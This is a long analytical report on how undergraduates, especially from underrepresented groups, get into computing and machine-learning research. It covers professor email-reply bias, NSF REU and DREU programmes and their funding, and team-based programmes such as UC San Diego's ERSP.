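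Among computing and engineering professors, the estimated gap was 18 points for Indian men, 17 for Chinese men, about 14 for Chinese, Indian and Black women, and about 10 for Black and Hispanic men. The gaps of 5 points for White women and 3 for Hispanic women were not statistically significant. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the research grew partly out of Milkman's experience as one of a few women among the PhD students around computer science. The experiment found no clear sign that these professors ignore White women's emails, though it couldn't test how professors treat women who join their labs.

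The gaps in reply rates were largest for students with Indian or Chinese names, but international students, many of whom have such names, make up most new computer-science PhD students in the Computing Research Association's figures. Black and Hispanic students are much rarer there, although professors answered their emails at least as often. Unanswered emails therefore can't be the main reason some groups are missing from PhD programmes. They could still matter more for students who have few other ways in.

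The ranking of fields is also less reliable than it looks, because every gap depends on how often professors answered White men. White men sent only about an eighth of the emails, which is probably around two dozen in human services. A few more replies to those emails would have widened the gap for all nine other groups.

Milkman and colleagues found that fields with a large gap for one group tended to have large gaps for the others, with an average correlation of 0.49. This is a reason to treat the nine groups as one, but some of the correlation would appear even if professors' treatment of the groups were unrelated, because each gap uses the same White men for comparison.

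### Pay and private universities

Bias was larger in better-paid fields. Milkman and colleagues compared 89 narrow subjects, where average salaries ranged from $30,211 in dance to $118,786 in medicine. For each additional $10,000 in average salary, the odds of a reply (the chance of a reply divided by the chance of none) were 16% lower for students other than White men. A 64% reply rate, for example, would fall to about 60%. The reply rate for White men did not change with pay.

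Higher-paid fields tended to have larger gaps, but there were exceptions. Computing and engineering professors had the highest average pay of the ten broad fields but a middling gap, while education had low pay and the second-largest gap. Milkman and colleagues discuss research suggesting that money makes people less generous and more accepting of inequality. They also acknowledge that higher-paid fields may attract different people or have different policies. Professors in those fields may also get more requests, and so have more reason to decide quickly whom to ignore. Machine-learning salaries have risen a great deal since 2004, but it would be a stretch to infer from this study that bias has risen with them.

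The gap was also larger at private universities, averaging 11.0 points compared with 3.6 at public ones. Most of the difference seems to come from how professors treated White men. In the study's fullest model, the odds of a reply at a public university were about 0.58 times those at a private one for White men, and 1.19 times for other students. (According to the article's text, White men did worse at private universities, but its table shows the opposite, and only the table is consistent with the larger gap there.) Neither a university's US News ranking nor a professor's seniority affected the gap.

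### Whether more diverse departments reply more evenly

Milkman and colleagues had expected less bias in fields and universities with more women and minorities, but found no such relationship. The estimate for women is fairly precise. If women's share of a field's professors were 20 percentage points higher, the reply rate for women students might be at most two points higher. The estimates for race are less certain, because few fields have many Black or Hispanic professors.

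Writing to a professor of the same background didn't help much either. Women did no better with women professors, and Black and Hispanic students did no better with professors of their own race. The exception was Chinese students, who were about 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to hear back from a Chinese professor, depending on the model. That would offset most of the gap they faced elsewhere.

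These results only partly fit the idea that labs stay unrepresentative because their members favour people like themselves. When the meeting was a week away, White professors analysed separately also answered White men more often than other students, but women, Black and Hispanic professors showed no clear preference for their own group. Referrals, however, go to people PhD students already know, so a more diverse group of PhD students could bring in a wider range of undergraduates even if a more diverse group of professors would answer the same emails.

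### How far the results apply to undergraduates

The fictional students asked about a PhD, and a PhD applicant might work full-time in the lab for years, which an undergraduate can't do. Some of the Santa Cruz professors also had a low opinion of unsolicited approaches or left the recruiting to PhD students. Undergraduates probably get fewer replies, but on their own campus they can mention a course they took with the professor or visit during office hours. It is hard to say whether the gaps between groups would be larger or smaller among undergraduates.

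The experiment also doesn't show who would have got a place in a lab, because it had to stop before any real student joined one. Nearly all the professors who answered were willing to offer some help or guidance, but a ten-minute chat is a much smaller commitment than a project. The students didn't send reminders, either. Some professors who didn't answer may have forgotten or missed the email, and a second message might have changed the gap.

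The emails mentioned no grades, courses or projects. They came from an unfamiliar web domain, and a professor who searched for the sender would have found nothing. Milkman and colleagues cite other research in which bias was strongest when a candidate's qualifications were unclear, and they suggest that students likely to face bias give more detail about themselves. That is sensible advice, but it puts the burden on the students whom professors already ignore most, and those with little experience have less to add.

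Professors may have inferred a student's class, birthplace or fluency in English from the name, as well as race. The researchers avoided English first names for the Chinese students, though many Chinese people in the United States use them. Some professors may have taken Chang Huang or Raj Singh for an international student and worried about funding or language. The experiment can't distinguish such guesses from dislike of the group, or deliberate bias from unconscious bias.

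### What an unanswered email costs

A student who hears nothing from one professor can write to another. If every professor answered independently at the next-week rates, 74% of White men and 64% of other students would get a reply after emailing one professor. After emailing three, 98% and 95% would have at least one reply. A persistent student would lose little, so much of the harm depends on whether students keep writing. The biochemistry major in Boyd and Lazar's survey shows how discouraging silence can be for someone who already feels unqualified.

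The gap would last longer if professors answered fewer emails. The table compares the experiment's response rates with a hypothetical case in which professors answer a fifth as many emails from each group.

| Professors contacted | White men, 2010 rates | Other students, 2010 rates | White men, a fifth of those rates | Other students, a fifth of those rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 64% | 15% | 13% |
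| 3 | 98% | 95% | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 99% | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 80% | 75% |

In the invented case, a gap of about five points remains even after ten emails, and many universities don't have ten machine-learning professors to write to.

AI may have pushed reply rates in that direction since 2010. A chatbot can now write a different, well-informed email to each of a hundred professors in a few minutes. This should help students who don't know the customs, because they can get the tone and structure right without a parent or friend to ask. But if everyone's email looks well-informed, professors will find it harder to tell who is really interested. If they also receive far more emails, they may answer fewer strangers and rely more on students from their own classes and on referrals.

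## The National Science Foundation's summer research programmes

Students who get no reply from professors can apply to a summer programme instead. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for undergraduate places in computing research in three main ways. At a Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU) site, a group of students spends the summer at one university. An REU supplement adds money to a professor's existing grant so that one or two undergraduates can join the project. The Distributed REU (DREU) programme, which the Computing Research Association (CRA) runs with NSF money, matches each student with a computing professor somewhere in the country.

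### Who applies and who chooses

Under the National Science Foundation's call for proposals, *Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU)* (2023), the professors who win funding, rather than NSF, design the application and choose the students. A typical site hosts eight to ten students a year and has funding for three years. At least half of its students must come from colleges with few research opportunities in science and engineering, including two-year colleges.

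The University of Maryland's *27 Undergraduates Complete UMD REU Program* (2026) describes an unusually large site with several AI projects. The site selected 27 students from nearly 400 applicants and divided them among seven teams for ten weeks. One team studied how AI systems handle hard questions that combine images and text. Another used machine learning to predict how human drivers behave around autonomous cars.

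Supplements leave more of the selection to the individual professor. NSF asks how the professor will select the student, but it also accepts requests that name a student already chosen, with a short biography and the reasons for the choice. A supplement can therefore pay a student who joined the lab through a class or a friend. This helps a student who would otherwise work unpaid, but it doesn't open the position to anyone else.

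NSF expected to make about 175 new site awards and 1,150 new supplement awards a year across all subjects. If each site runs for three years and takes nine students a year, about 4,700 students attend a site each year. If each supplement supports one or two students, supplements add another 1,150 to 2,300. By this rough estimate, between a fifth and a third of REU students are on supplements.

DREU has a single national application. Students can name professors they would like to work with, but don't have to. According to the Computing Research Association, evaluators consider grades, letters, skills and potential for graduate school, and give special consideration to students from colleges with little research. Students who already have a place in graduate school are less likely to get funding than those who are still undecided.

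The table compares the three routes.

| | REU site | REU supplement | DREU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The site's professors | The professor with the grant | CRA, which also arranges the match |
| Length | Varies, often about ten weeks | Summer or academic year | Ten weeks, full-time |
| Stipend | About $700 a week | About $700 a week in summer | About $700 a week |
| Housing | Usually in the site's budget | Can be in the budget | The student finds it |
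| Recommendation letters | Each site decides | The professor decides | Two, or at least one for the AI track |
| Citizenship | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | The same | The same for the AI track, with a few places for others in the main programme in 2025 |

The DREU stipend figure comes from the University of Hawaii's *Distributed Research Experiences for Undergraduates (DREU)* (2024). CRA's own page for 2025 gives $8,500 in one place and $7,000 in another, probably because it mixes text from different years.

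### Which filters remain

REU students receive a stipend instead of working for free, and they apply through a form instead of having to persuade a stranger by email. NSF's public directory lets students find sites without knowing anyone in a lab. The rule about colleges with little research helps students who have no lab on their own campus. Together these features weaken all four filters that Guillory described, at least for students who have heard of REUs.

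Requiring recommendation letters brings back part of the barrier that the application form removes. The Computing Research Association (CRA)'s *NSF DREU 2026 Student Application* requires two recommenders, who are hard to find for students who have taken only large classes. CRA's *DREU-QIS & AI 2026 Student Application*, for the programme's quantum and AI tracks, requires only one, which should make it easier for these students to apply. CRA could check whether it does by comparing the two pools of applicants.

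Contacts also help applicants. In *Ten simple rules for students navigating summer research experiences for undergraduates* (2023), Manzanares, Peña and colleagues draw on their experience running programmes at Caltech, Stanford and Purdue. They advise applicants to ask at least three people about opportunities, have mentors read their drafts, and get professors to introduce them to colleagues elsewhere, because "word-of-mouth referrals can go a long way". Some programmes require applicants to contact a professor first. The advice is meant to help first-generation and low-income students, but students who already know researchers will find it easiest to follow.

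DREU accepted 63 of 862 applicants in 2026, according to the University of North Carolina at Greensboro's *Two Computer Science Students Selected for NSF DREU PROGRAM* (2026). That is 7%, about the same as at Maryland. A student with a 7% chance at each of five programmes would have about a 30% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. In practice, the same strong applicants probably get several offers, and a weak recommendation letter hurts a student at every programme.

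With so many applicants, programmes for beginners can end up choosing students who already have research experience. William Gasarch, who has helped organise the Maryland programme since 2013, told the University of Maryland that students now arrive better prepared and that "many of them started doing research in high school". Gasarch welcomes this, and it probably does lead to better projects. But high-school research also depends on money and contacts, so a site that rewards it can favour students who had those advantages before college. DREU doesn't require research experience, though its evaluators take it into account.

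Timing also keeps some students out. According to Manzanares and colleagues, most programmes take applications between autumn and winter and announce decisions in spring. A first-year student who learns about REUs in February has probably missed most deadlines for that summer. NSF says that the vast majority of REU students have been in their third or fourth year, and it encourages sites to take younger students. A student who first attends an REU the summer before the final year can still get a recommendation letter in time for PhD applications, but has little time to finish a paper.

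### What the stipend covers

A stipend of $700 for a 40-hour week comes to $17.50 an hour before tax. At a site that also pays for housing and meals, the student could save much of it. NSF normally allows sites up to $1,550 per student per week, including the stipend, which leaves $850 for housing, food, travel and running costs. Sites can't charge an application fee or make students pay tuition. NSF also encourages sites to pay the stipend in instalments, because a student without savings can't wait until August for money to live on.

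DREU students may have less left over. The Computing Research Association (CRA) offers help with relocation and conference travel, but students have to find their own lodging, and the CRA lists no separate money for it. If a student pays $3,000 for a room over the summer, a $7,000 stipend leaves $4,000, or $10 an hour for 400 hours of work. A student still bound by a lease at home would have even less. The CRA books flights directly, but students who travel by car or bus have to pay first and claim the money back.

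DREU also lets students work at their own university. UNCG reported on two students, one who went to the University of Florida and one who worked with a UNCG professor on finding relevant information for complex medical questions. Staying at their own university helps students who have a lease, a family or a local job, if there is a suitable professor there. Supplements can also help, since they can pay computing students during the academic year, according to an older letter from the National Science Foundation.

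The stipend may matter more after students join than when they choose a programme. In the surveys by Economy and colleagues, different groups valued it about equally when accepting a place. But *Who is Represented in the Research on Undergraduate Research Experiences*, a review of studies in the natural sciences, cites a finding by Cooper and colleagues that first-generation students were more likely to stay in research for the money, while other students were more likely to stay because they felt they were gaining skills and knowledge. The review does not report how large the difference was.

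### Students without US citizenship or residence

The citizenship rule excludes international students regardless of their ability or connections. They can still join a lab through a professor who has other funding, and some summer programmes without NSF funding accept them. DREU's main programme welcomed their applications in 2025 but warned that it could take few of them, and the AI track accepts no international students.

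The rule probably does little to reduce the number of international students in US PhD programmes, since they make up most of the new computer-science students there. It matters more to an international undergraduate at a small US college, who may have neither a local lab nor a funded way to reach one elsewhere. The same is true of undocumented students, whom Manzanares and colleagues direct to separate lists of programmes.

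### Who took part in 2023

The Computing Research Association's evaluation centre surveyed students as they started summer research programmes in 2023 and received 725 responses. The survey covered REU sites and supplements, DREU, and some programmes without NSF money. Only about 460 students answered the questions about their background, so the percentages describe only that group. The table compares these students with the 2021 applicants studied by Rorrer and colleagues and with computer-science undergraduates in 2024–25.

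| Group | Survey respondents, 2023 | REU applicants, 2021 | Undergraduates, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.5% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Black | 15.8% | – | 8.2% of US residents |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | – | 15.7% of US residents |
| First-generation | 21.8% | 19.1% | – |

Women were clearly better represented among respondents than among undergraduates. Even if none of the 257 respondents who skipped the question were women, women would make up 27% of the 725 respondents. Under the same assumption, Black students would make up about 10%, slightly above their share of undergraduates. The difference for Hispanic students is small enough to be due to chance. The survey let students choose several racial groups, while the enrolment figures count multiracial students separately, so the survey's shares for Black and Hispanic students are somewhat high by comparison.

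The share of women among respondents was also seven percentage points higher than among applicants two years earlier. Programmes may have chosen women more often than men, or women may have been more willing to answer the survey. DREU could explain part of the gap, because until recently it gave priority to students who would advance its diversity goals. CRA doesn't publish respondents' backgrounds by programme, so these explanations are hard to separate.

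The students came from 268 colleges and universities. Of the 262 that CRA could classify, 35.9% were in the highest research category, 2.3% were historically Black and about 4% were two-year colleges. These percentages count institutions rather than students, and a large research university may send several students while a small college sends one. If each of the 94 top research universities had four respondents and every other institution had two, more than half the students would come from those 94. CRA's published figures therefore can't show whether REU sites meet NSF's requirement to recruit half their students from colleges with limited research.

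Before college, 57.8% of respondents had learned a programming language and 35.1% had worked on software or hardware projects. Men were more likely than women to have done such projects (43.2% against 26.1%). In college, 28.9% of all respondents had worked as teaching assistants, a job that gives students a professor to ask for a recommendation letter. The survey has no matching figures for applicants who were rejected, so it can't show whether any of this experience helped respondents get in.

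### Whether the programmes lead more students to do PhDs

NSF pays for REUs partly to bring more students into research careers. Rorrer and colleagues cite many studies in which undergraduate research created an interest in graduate school or strengthened existing plans. Strengthening existing plans does less for this aim, because making a student more certain about a PhD they were already going to do does not produce an additional researcher.

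The main difficulty in measuring the programmes' effect is self-selection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computing students already plan to do a PhD. If 40 of them apply for summer research, along with 45 of the other 900, and a programme picks from the applicants at random, about 47% of its students will be planning a PhD, compared with 7% of the students who didn't apply. A survey at the end of the summer would show a gap of 40 percentage points even if the programme had changed nobody's mind.

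Real programmes don't pick participants at random, which makes the problem worse. DREU's evaluators look for potential to succeed in graduate school, so its participants should do well there even if the summer has no effect. Preferring students who are undecided about graduate school probably lowers the share of participants who go on to a PhD, but increases the number whose decision the summer could change. A programme that judged itself only by how many alumni started PhDs would have a reason to drop that preference.

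Adjusting for grades and background removes only part of the bias, because two students with the same grades can differ greatly in how much they want to do research. Xiang and colleagues found that applicants with research experience had an advantage in PhD offers, but that advantage could partly reflect this difference in motivation. Their study also includes only people who applied for a PhD, so it can't show whether research led anyone to apply.

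CRA handles the problem differently, by surveying the same students about their plans before the programme, just after it and, if they agree, about a year later. This shows whether plans changed, so a student who started out keen doesn't count as a success merely for staying keen. But plans change in college anyway, and everyone surveyed did some kind of formal research, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. One year is also too short to observe most PhD enrolment, because a student who takes part after the second year won't apply until more than a year later.

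Assigning places by lottery would give stronger evidence, but few researchers have done this. *Who is Represented in the Research on Undergraduate Research Experiences* examined 147 articles on natural-science students in the United States, published between 2014 and 2020. It repeats earlier reviewers' criticisms that the literature has few randomised controlled studies and few multi-institution studies, and that self-selection may leave privileged students overrepresented. The review excluded studies that covered only technology, engineering or mathematics, so its count is weak evidence about computing.

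The same review found that 62% of the articles considered some aspect of students' background in their analysis, usually gender or race. Few considered income or whether students' parents had been to college. The programmes could therefore benefit students on average but help only slightly those they are most meant to reach. Rorrer and colleagues cite a more hopeful finding, that confidence and interest in a science career rose more among participants from underrepresented groups. However, those participants may have gained more confidence because they started with less, so the finding does not show that research places help them more than another kind of support would.

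DREU could run a lottery without lowering its standards. With 862 applicants for 63 places, it presumably turns away many students who are about as good as those it accepts. It could choose 126 finalists, pick 63 of them at random, and check several years later who had started a PhD. If 30% of the unsuccessful finalists had done so, about 54% of participants would need to have done so for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five years of lotteries, about 41% would be enough. Some unsuccessful finalists would find research elsewhere, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of doing research at all.

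Programmes that score their applicants could get similar evidence without a lottery by comparing students just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be almost equally strong. A single site with ten places would learn very little from this, but dozens of sites that used the same scoring could pool their results.

HigherGov's *Expanding undergraduate research experiences in computing* reproduces NSF's description of a $5 million award to CRA in April 2026. CRA will pay undergraduates to work on existing computing grants and evaluate the scheme by comparing them with students in other REU programmes. The comparison could show whether optional extras such as mentor training make a difference, but not whether a paid research place leads more students to do PhDs, because both groups will have paid places.

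For now, it is easier to believe that REUs help students who already wanted a research career than that they create many new researchers. An REU gives these students a recommendation letter and research experience, which PhD committees seem to reward. A summer in a lab may also persuade some undecided students to do a PhD and others not to, which can be just as useful to them.

### Funding and places in late 2026

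The programmes have so far survived two attempts to cut NSF's budget by more than half. In 2025 the Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, a cut of 56.9% according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress instead largely preserved core research funding when it finished the 2026 budget in January, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from ASME, a professional society of engineers. NSF received $8.75 billion, about 1% less than the year before.

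In April 2026 the administration again proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) budget, by 54% for fiscal 2027, along with other proposals that Congress had already rejected (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $15.0 million for REU in all subjects, about 82% less than the $84.8 million NSF estimated for fiscal 2024. REU would therefore lose a much larger share of its funding than NSF as a whole.

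At the usual maximum of $15,500 per student for ten weeks, $84.8 million pays for about 5,500 students and $15 million for fewer than 1,000. These NSF estimates suggest that the request would also reduce places indirectly.

| | Fiscal 2025 plan | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in all NSF activities | 30,700 | 8,300 | −73% |
| PhD and other graduate students | 40,200 | 13,000 | −68% |
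| New research grants | 5,800 | 2,100 | −64% |
| Computing directorate | $933 million | $346 million | −63% |
| AI research, across NSF | $965 million | $655 million | −32% |

A supplement can only be added to a grant, so with fewer grants, fewer labs could ask for one, and the labs that could would have fewer graduate students to act as mentors. Machine-learning labs might do better than other computing labs, because the request protects AI more than most subjects, but they would still lose money.

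Congress does not have to follow the request. Even if NSF's total stays the same, the amount for REU could still change, because NSF itself divides most of the money among its programmes. NSF's *Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU)* shows that the notice to universities was still open when NSF updated the notice in August 2026, and lists the next deadline as August 18, 2027. The notice still lists $84.8 million and up to 1,350 awards, but these figures match the 2023 call and are probably not a new estimate.

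The number of places in computing alone is uncertain. Rorrer and colleagues give 735 students a year at about 270 programmes, but these figures are so close to the 725 respondents and 268 home institutions in CRA's 2023 survey that they may actually count the students who answered and the colleges they came from. If computing gets the same share of REU money as it does of NSF's research budget, about 11%, then on the 2024 estimate that would pay for roughly 600 ten-week places at the maximum cost, and more if places cost less. The true number could be well above or below this, because the share of money spent on REU may vary widely between NSF's subjects.

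Two new awards add places in 2026. The Computing Research Association's (CRA's) $5 million award would cover about 320 summer students at the full $15,500 each, or about 700 if it paid only for $7,000 stipends, before deducting CRA's own costs. King's *Computing Research Association (CRA) to fund REU Supplements Starting April 15, 2026* lists 16 NSF computing programmes whose grant holders can ask for the money, including Robust Intelligence, which funds AI research. The award is a pilot that ends in March 2027 and is only for domestic students. Matching students with mentors is optional, so professors can presumably still use the money for students they already know.

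The other award is smaller but more relevant to machine learning. The National Science Foundation's *Distributed Research Experiences for Undergraduates in Artificial Intelligence* gives CRA $400,000 to set up DREU's AI track. NSF's reason is that many undergraduates have little access to AI research, particularly at institutions without an active AI group. Even if all the money went to students, at $7,000 each for a stipend and $750 for relocation, it would pay for only about 50 of them.

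Short-term funding also makes it harder for students to plan. The priority deadline for the AI track in 2026 was April 15, and CRA warned that places depended on funding. Students who can afford to wait might keep the summer open until May, but those who need an income may have to accept another job first, even though the programme would have paid them.

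## Group research programmes with an open application

A department can also create research places on its own campus during the academic year, at a much lower cost per student than a summer programme. The best-studied example in computing is the Early Research Scholars Program (ERSP) at the University of California, San Diego. Since 2014 it has placed teams of about four second-year students in existing research groups. *Scaling and Adapting a Program for Early Undergraduate Research in Computing* (Alvarado, Hummel and colleagues, 2022) explains how to run it.

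### From application to poster

Students apply in their first year at the university or as incoming transfers. UC San Diego's *eligibility requirements* exclude anyone who has completed an advanced computing course, with some exceptions each year. This reserves the places for beginners, who might lose out to more experienced applicants at an REU site.

Reviewers read only short essays, so applicants don't need high grades, a recommendation letter or a contact in a lab. The 2022 guide lists three questions: what the student hopes to get out of the programme, how belonging to a minority group affects people in computing, and how the student would help make the field more diverse. Two reviewers score the answers, and the two diversity essays count most. For 2025–26, UC San Diego's *Applying to ERSP* also asks how the programme would help the applicant overcome barriers such as a lack of money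 or role models.

*Evaluating a Scalable Program for Undergraduate CS Research* (Alvarado, Villazon and Tamer, 2019) reports that about 30% of applicants get in. That is roughly four times the rate for DREU. But the programme also screens applicants by their essays. In the first four years, everyone who scored above a threshold became a finalist, and a lottery decided which finalists got a place. The programme admitted 153 students and turned down 38 finalists. A 30% acceptance rate would mean about 510 people applied, so around six in ten must have fallen short on their essays. A student with a friend who has been through the programme probably has a better idea of what reviewers want.

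Before the autumn term, professors describe their projects, list the skills students will have to learn and say when their group meets. Students rate their interest in each project, and the organisers match them to projects by interest and timetable. They try not to leave a team of three or four with only one woman or only one student from an underrepresented racial group.

In the first ten-week term, the students take a course on how to do research. They learn to read papers and search the literature, practise on papers from their own project, and finish with a written proposal. They carry out the proposal over the next two terms and present a poster at the end.

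Students get course credit instead of pay. UC San Diego counts the first course as one advanced elective and the two terms of research as another. Alvarado and colleagues chose credit because students with a full load of classes need to free up time for research. Because the research replaces two classes, it can fit around a job.

Two people mentor each team. The technical mentor, usually a professor but sometimes a postdoc or PhD student, guides the project. The central mentor is a graduate student whom the programme pays to meet every team each week and help with planning, teamwork and basic technical problems. At San Diego, one central mentor working 20 hours a week looks after up to 14 teams.

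Teams meet each mentor for 30 to 60 minutes a week (Alvarado, Gray and colleagues, 2021, *The Role of Mentoring in a Dual-Mentored Scalable CS Research Program*). An hour with four students works out to 15 minutes each, the same amount Keith at Santa Cruz set aside for an undergraduate. The technical mentor therefore saves time more because someone else teaches the beginners how research works than because meetings are shorter. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours this saves.

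The 2022 guide puts the cost at about $1,500 per student per year, a tenth of the maximum NSF normally allows for a ten-week summer place. That covers the central mentor, part of the director's summer salary and some events, but not teaching the research course or the technical mentors' time.

ERSP takes about 40 students a year at San Diego, or 10% of those eligible, and needs about a fifth of the department's professors. If every professor took a team each year, half of the eligible students could take part. Machine-learning professors might find this harder than other professors would. Some students struggled with the mathematics and unfamiliar software in machine-learning projects, so San Diego added an introduction to machine learning to the research course. The guide suggests starting such projects by testing simple models with existing tools.

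### Grades, retention and later research

The 2019 evaluation, by Alvarado and her colleagues, covers the first four cohorts. Alvarado founded ERSP and has co-written much of the research on it. The evaluation compared 114 students who completed the programme with the 38 finalists who lost the lottery and with 784 students who resembled the participants in year of entry, gender, major and minority status. The retention figures cover only students who entered the university in a computing major.

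| Group | Students | Average grade (out of 4) | Students in retention count | Still in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ERSP | 114 | 3.54 | 56 | 98% |
| Finalists without a place | 38 | 3.40 | 21 | 95% |
| Matched students | 784 | 3.26 | 615 | 84% |

The finalists never took part, yet compared with the larger group, they had half of the participants' advantage in grades and most of their advantage in retention. Matching on gender, race and major did not remove this self-selection, so the larger group would be a misleading comparison by itself.

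The remaining gap in grades between participants and finalists was barely significant (p = 0.04), and it probably overstates the programme's effect. The evaluation left out 39 students who had declined their place or withdrawn, and whose grades averaged 3.39. The finalists had no place to give up, so their group still includes the kind of student who would have dropped out. Including the 39 students brings the average for all lottery winners to 3.50 and reduces the gap from 0.14 to 0.10. With so few finalists, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

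The evaluation used the Data Buddies Survey to compare ERSP with more traditional research positions. It matched participants from the first three cohorts with students elsewhere who had done an REU at their own university during the academic year, and with students who had never done one. In the first two cohorts, ERSP students were about as confident as the REU students and felt they belonged in computing about as much, except that the second cohort was less confident of finding a job. But ERSP students also did no better than students without an REU, so matching the REU students is a modest result.

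The third cohort scored higher than both groups on confidence in finishing their degree, confidence in getting into graduate school, and sense of belonging. Alvarado and colleagues suggest that better mentor training and better-defined projects may explain the change. But the reported averages are consistent with groups of only 17 to 19 students, so an unusually confident cohort could also plausibly explain it.

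In a follow-up survey of these cohorts, 36 of 63 respondents (57%) had done more research after ERSP. Fifteen had continued their ERSP project, and 26 had done a separate one. By comparison, 39% of all computing students graduating from San Diego in 2018 reported any undergraduate research. Twelve of the 63 were interested in a PhD. The researchers didn't survey the finalists, so it is unclear how many of the 36 would have done research without ERSP.

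Redfield, Sidhu and colleagues (2024) matched students more closely in a later study, *A Longitudinal Study of the Relationship Between Early Undergraduate Research and Academic Outcomes*. They paired 190 participants at San Diego and 38 at UC Santa Barbara with non-participants who were similar, including in their grades before the programme. Participants' later grades were about 0.08 points higher at both universities, a difference that was not statistically significant. The grade gaps by race and by parents' education were about the same after the programme as before it.

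Retention looked more promising. At San Diego, 97% of participants stayed in computing, compared with 89% of the comparison students. At Santa Barbara, the figures were 100% and 92%. Neither difference was statistically significant alone. Across the two universities, 3 of 131 participants left computing, compared with 13 of 131 comparison students. If both groups were equally likely to leave, a split this uneven would occur about once in 50 times.

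Part of that gap may come from how Redfield and colleagues counted. They knew the comparison students' majors only at admission and at the end, so they counted students who left computing in the first year among those who left. Participants who were still in computing when ERSP began had already got through that year. The study also covered only participants who completed the programme. ERSP may help some students stay in computing, but these results don't establish that it does.

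### Copies at other universities

The Computing Research Association's *Expanding the Research Pipeline* (2023) reports on the first four universities to run ERSP. The table compares participants with the students majoring in the subject.

| University | Participants | Completed the programme | Women and non-binary participants | Women among majors | Black, Latino and Indigenous participants | Same groups among majors |
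|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | 339 | 97% in later years | 60% | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| UC Santa Barbara | 80 | 95% | 50% | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Illinois Chicago | 83 | 94% | 61% | 21% | 25% | – |
| Stanford | 135 | 97% | 40% | 34% | 21% | 15% |

The programmes at all three public universities attracted a far higher share of women than their departments have. At Stanford, the share was only slightly higher than among its majors. Stanford left the question about making computing more diverse out of its application, and many of its students did single-term projects, so either difference might explain the result. Women also made up a larger share of majors at Stanford than at the public universities.

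Four more universities had joined by 2022, with varying success. The University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the programme much as San Diego did and kept most of its students. At North Carolina State, required courses left second-years little room for research. The university already had a large research programme in which older students worked alone, and it had not managed to introduce teams.

Southern Connecticut State and Texas Southern, a historically Black university, moved the programme to the third and fourth years. Texas Southern also had to fit the whole project into one semester by merging it with an existing final-year course. Its director told the Computing Research Association that professors have heavy teaching loads and few do research. A better application process can't make up for a lack of labs, but the director suggested that technical mentors from other universities could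 take on Texas Southern's teams.

In survey data from three of the universities, participants were three times as likely as students without an REU to want a graduate degree, after adjusting for gender, race, family background and academic background. The adjustments didn't include whether students wanted a graduate degree before they applied. Participants were no less likely than others to consider leaving computing.

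The model has continued to spread. Brigham Young University has an *Early Research Scholars Program*, which also uses teams of four. UC Santa Barbara took applications in spring 2026 for the following academic year.

### Machine-learning teams in Wisconsin

The Informatics Skunkworks at the University of Wisconsin–Madison uses machine learning to study materials. It started in 2015 with 15 students and three mentors. In autumn 2021 it had 57 students on research projects with ten mentors, and another 38 in an introductory course, according to *Authentic Undergraduate Research in Machine Learning with The Informatics Skunkworks*.

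The group lists its projects on a website, emails engineering and computing students, and holds online information sessions. Students with enough background join a research team straight away. The others spend a semester in the introductory course, which has no enrolment limit. They learn the basics of machine learning and the group's own software, which automates common steps such as training and testing a model. About half of them later join a research team.

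Unlike ERSP, which chooses among applicants before they start, the Skunkworks lets beginners in, and about half of them leave after the course. A student who writes a poor essay can still show ability by doing the work, but must work unpaid for a semester before doing any research. The recommended commitment is about ten hours a week, for credit where the university offers it. Mentors said some keen students who took part without credit fell behind because they put their other classes first.

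The programme's developers write that the course "dramatically" reduces the time mentors need to spend on beginners, but they don't say by how many hours. The saving could be large. Assume that mentors would otherwise spend ten hours teaching the basics to each of the 38 students, and that each class meeting lasts an hour. The mentors would spend 380 hours in total, while one instructor holding three meetings a week for 15 weeks would spend 45, plus preparation and marking. The labs also avoid training students who lose interest during the course. Having to train such students was one of the Santa Cruz professors' main complaints.

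The evaluation doesn't report participants' gender, race or income, so it can't show whether open recruiting brought in students whom labs usually miss. Evidence on learning is also limited, because only 15 of the 95 students answered the final survey. Those 15 rated their machine-learning skills at 3.78 out of 5, compared with 2.56 in the first survey. Their ratings of general research skills and confidence hardly changed. The group had published seven journal papers since it began.

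Students at universities without such a group can take a similar course. The Undergraduate Machine Learning Research community runs a one-semester remote course, open to everyone, that aims to prepare complete beginners for research. Students who finish it still have to find a lab.

### Labs that publish how to join

The simplest measure is a web page that explains how to get a place. A good example is *How to join?* from MOGU Lab, a machine-learning lab at Wellesley College in Massachusetts. It names the person to email and lists what to cover: which of the lab's topics interest the student, what they hope to gain, any related experience, how many hours they can give, and anything else the lab should know. It also explains which courses suit each kind of project, says that summer work is paid, and reassures students that they are good enough to do research.

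A page like this would have helped the physics major in Boyd and Lazar's survey who had no idea how to begin. Every applicant can also learn from it what professors such as Tessa at Santa Cruz want to hear. The lab accepts both career prospects and being "curious about trying something new" as goals. Hendricks recommends going further and dropping requirements for grades, year of study and major, because students who work long hours often have lower grades.

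Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing such instructions changes who applies. The effect may be small, because students have to find the page first, and most who find it already know that labs take undergraduates. MOGU Lab accepts only Wellesley students and had filled its places for spring and summer 2025, though students could leave their details for the next opening. A department could test this with little effort by asking half of its labs, chosen at random, to publish instructions a year before the rest, and comparing who writes to each group.

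### Research as part of the degree

Universities can also remove the application by making research part of the course, as Baghban Karimi and colleagues found European institutions tend to do. Their working group, whose report came out in February 2026, also found that programmes differed widely in aims and design. Other findings suggest that access depends on more than the number of places. How far students saw themselves as scientists differed significantly between those who identified with a marginalised group and those who did not, and between students with different amounts of research experience.

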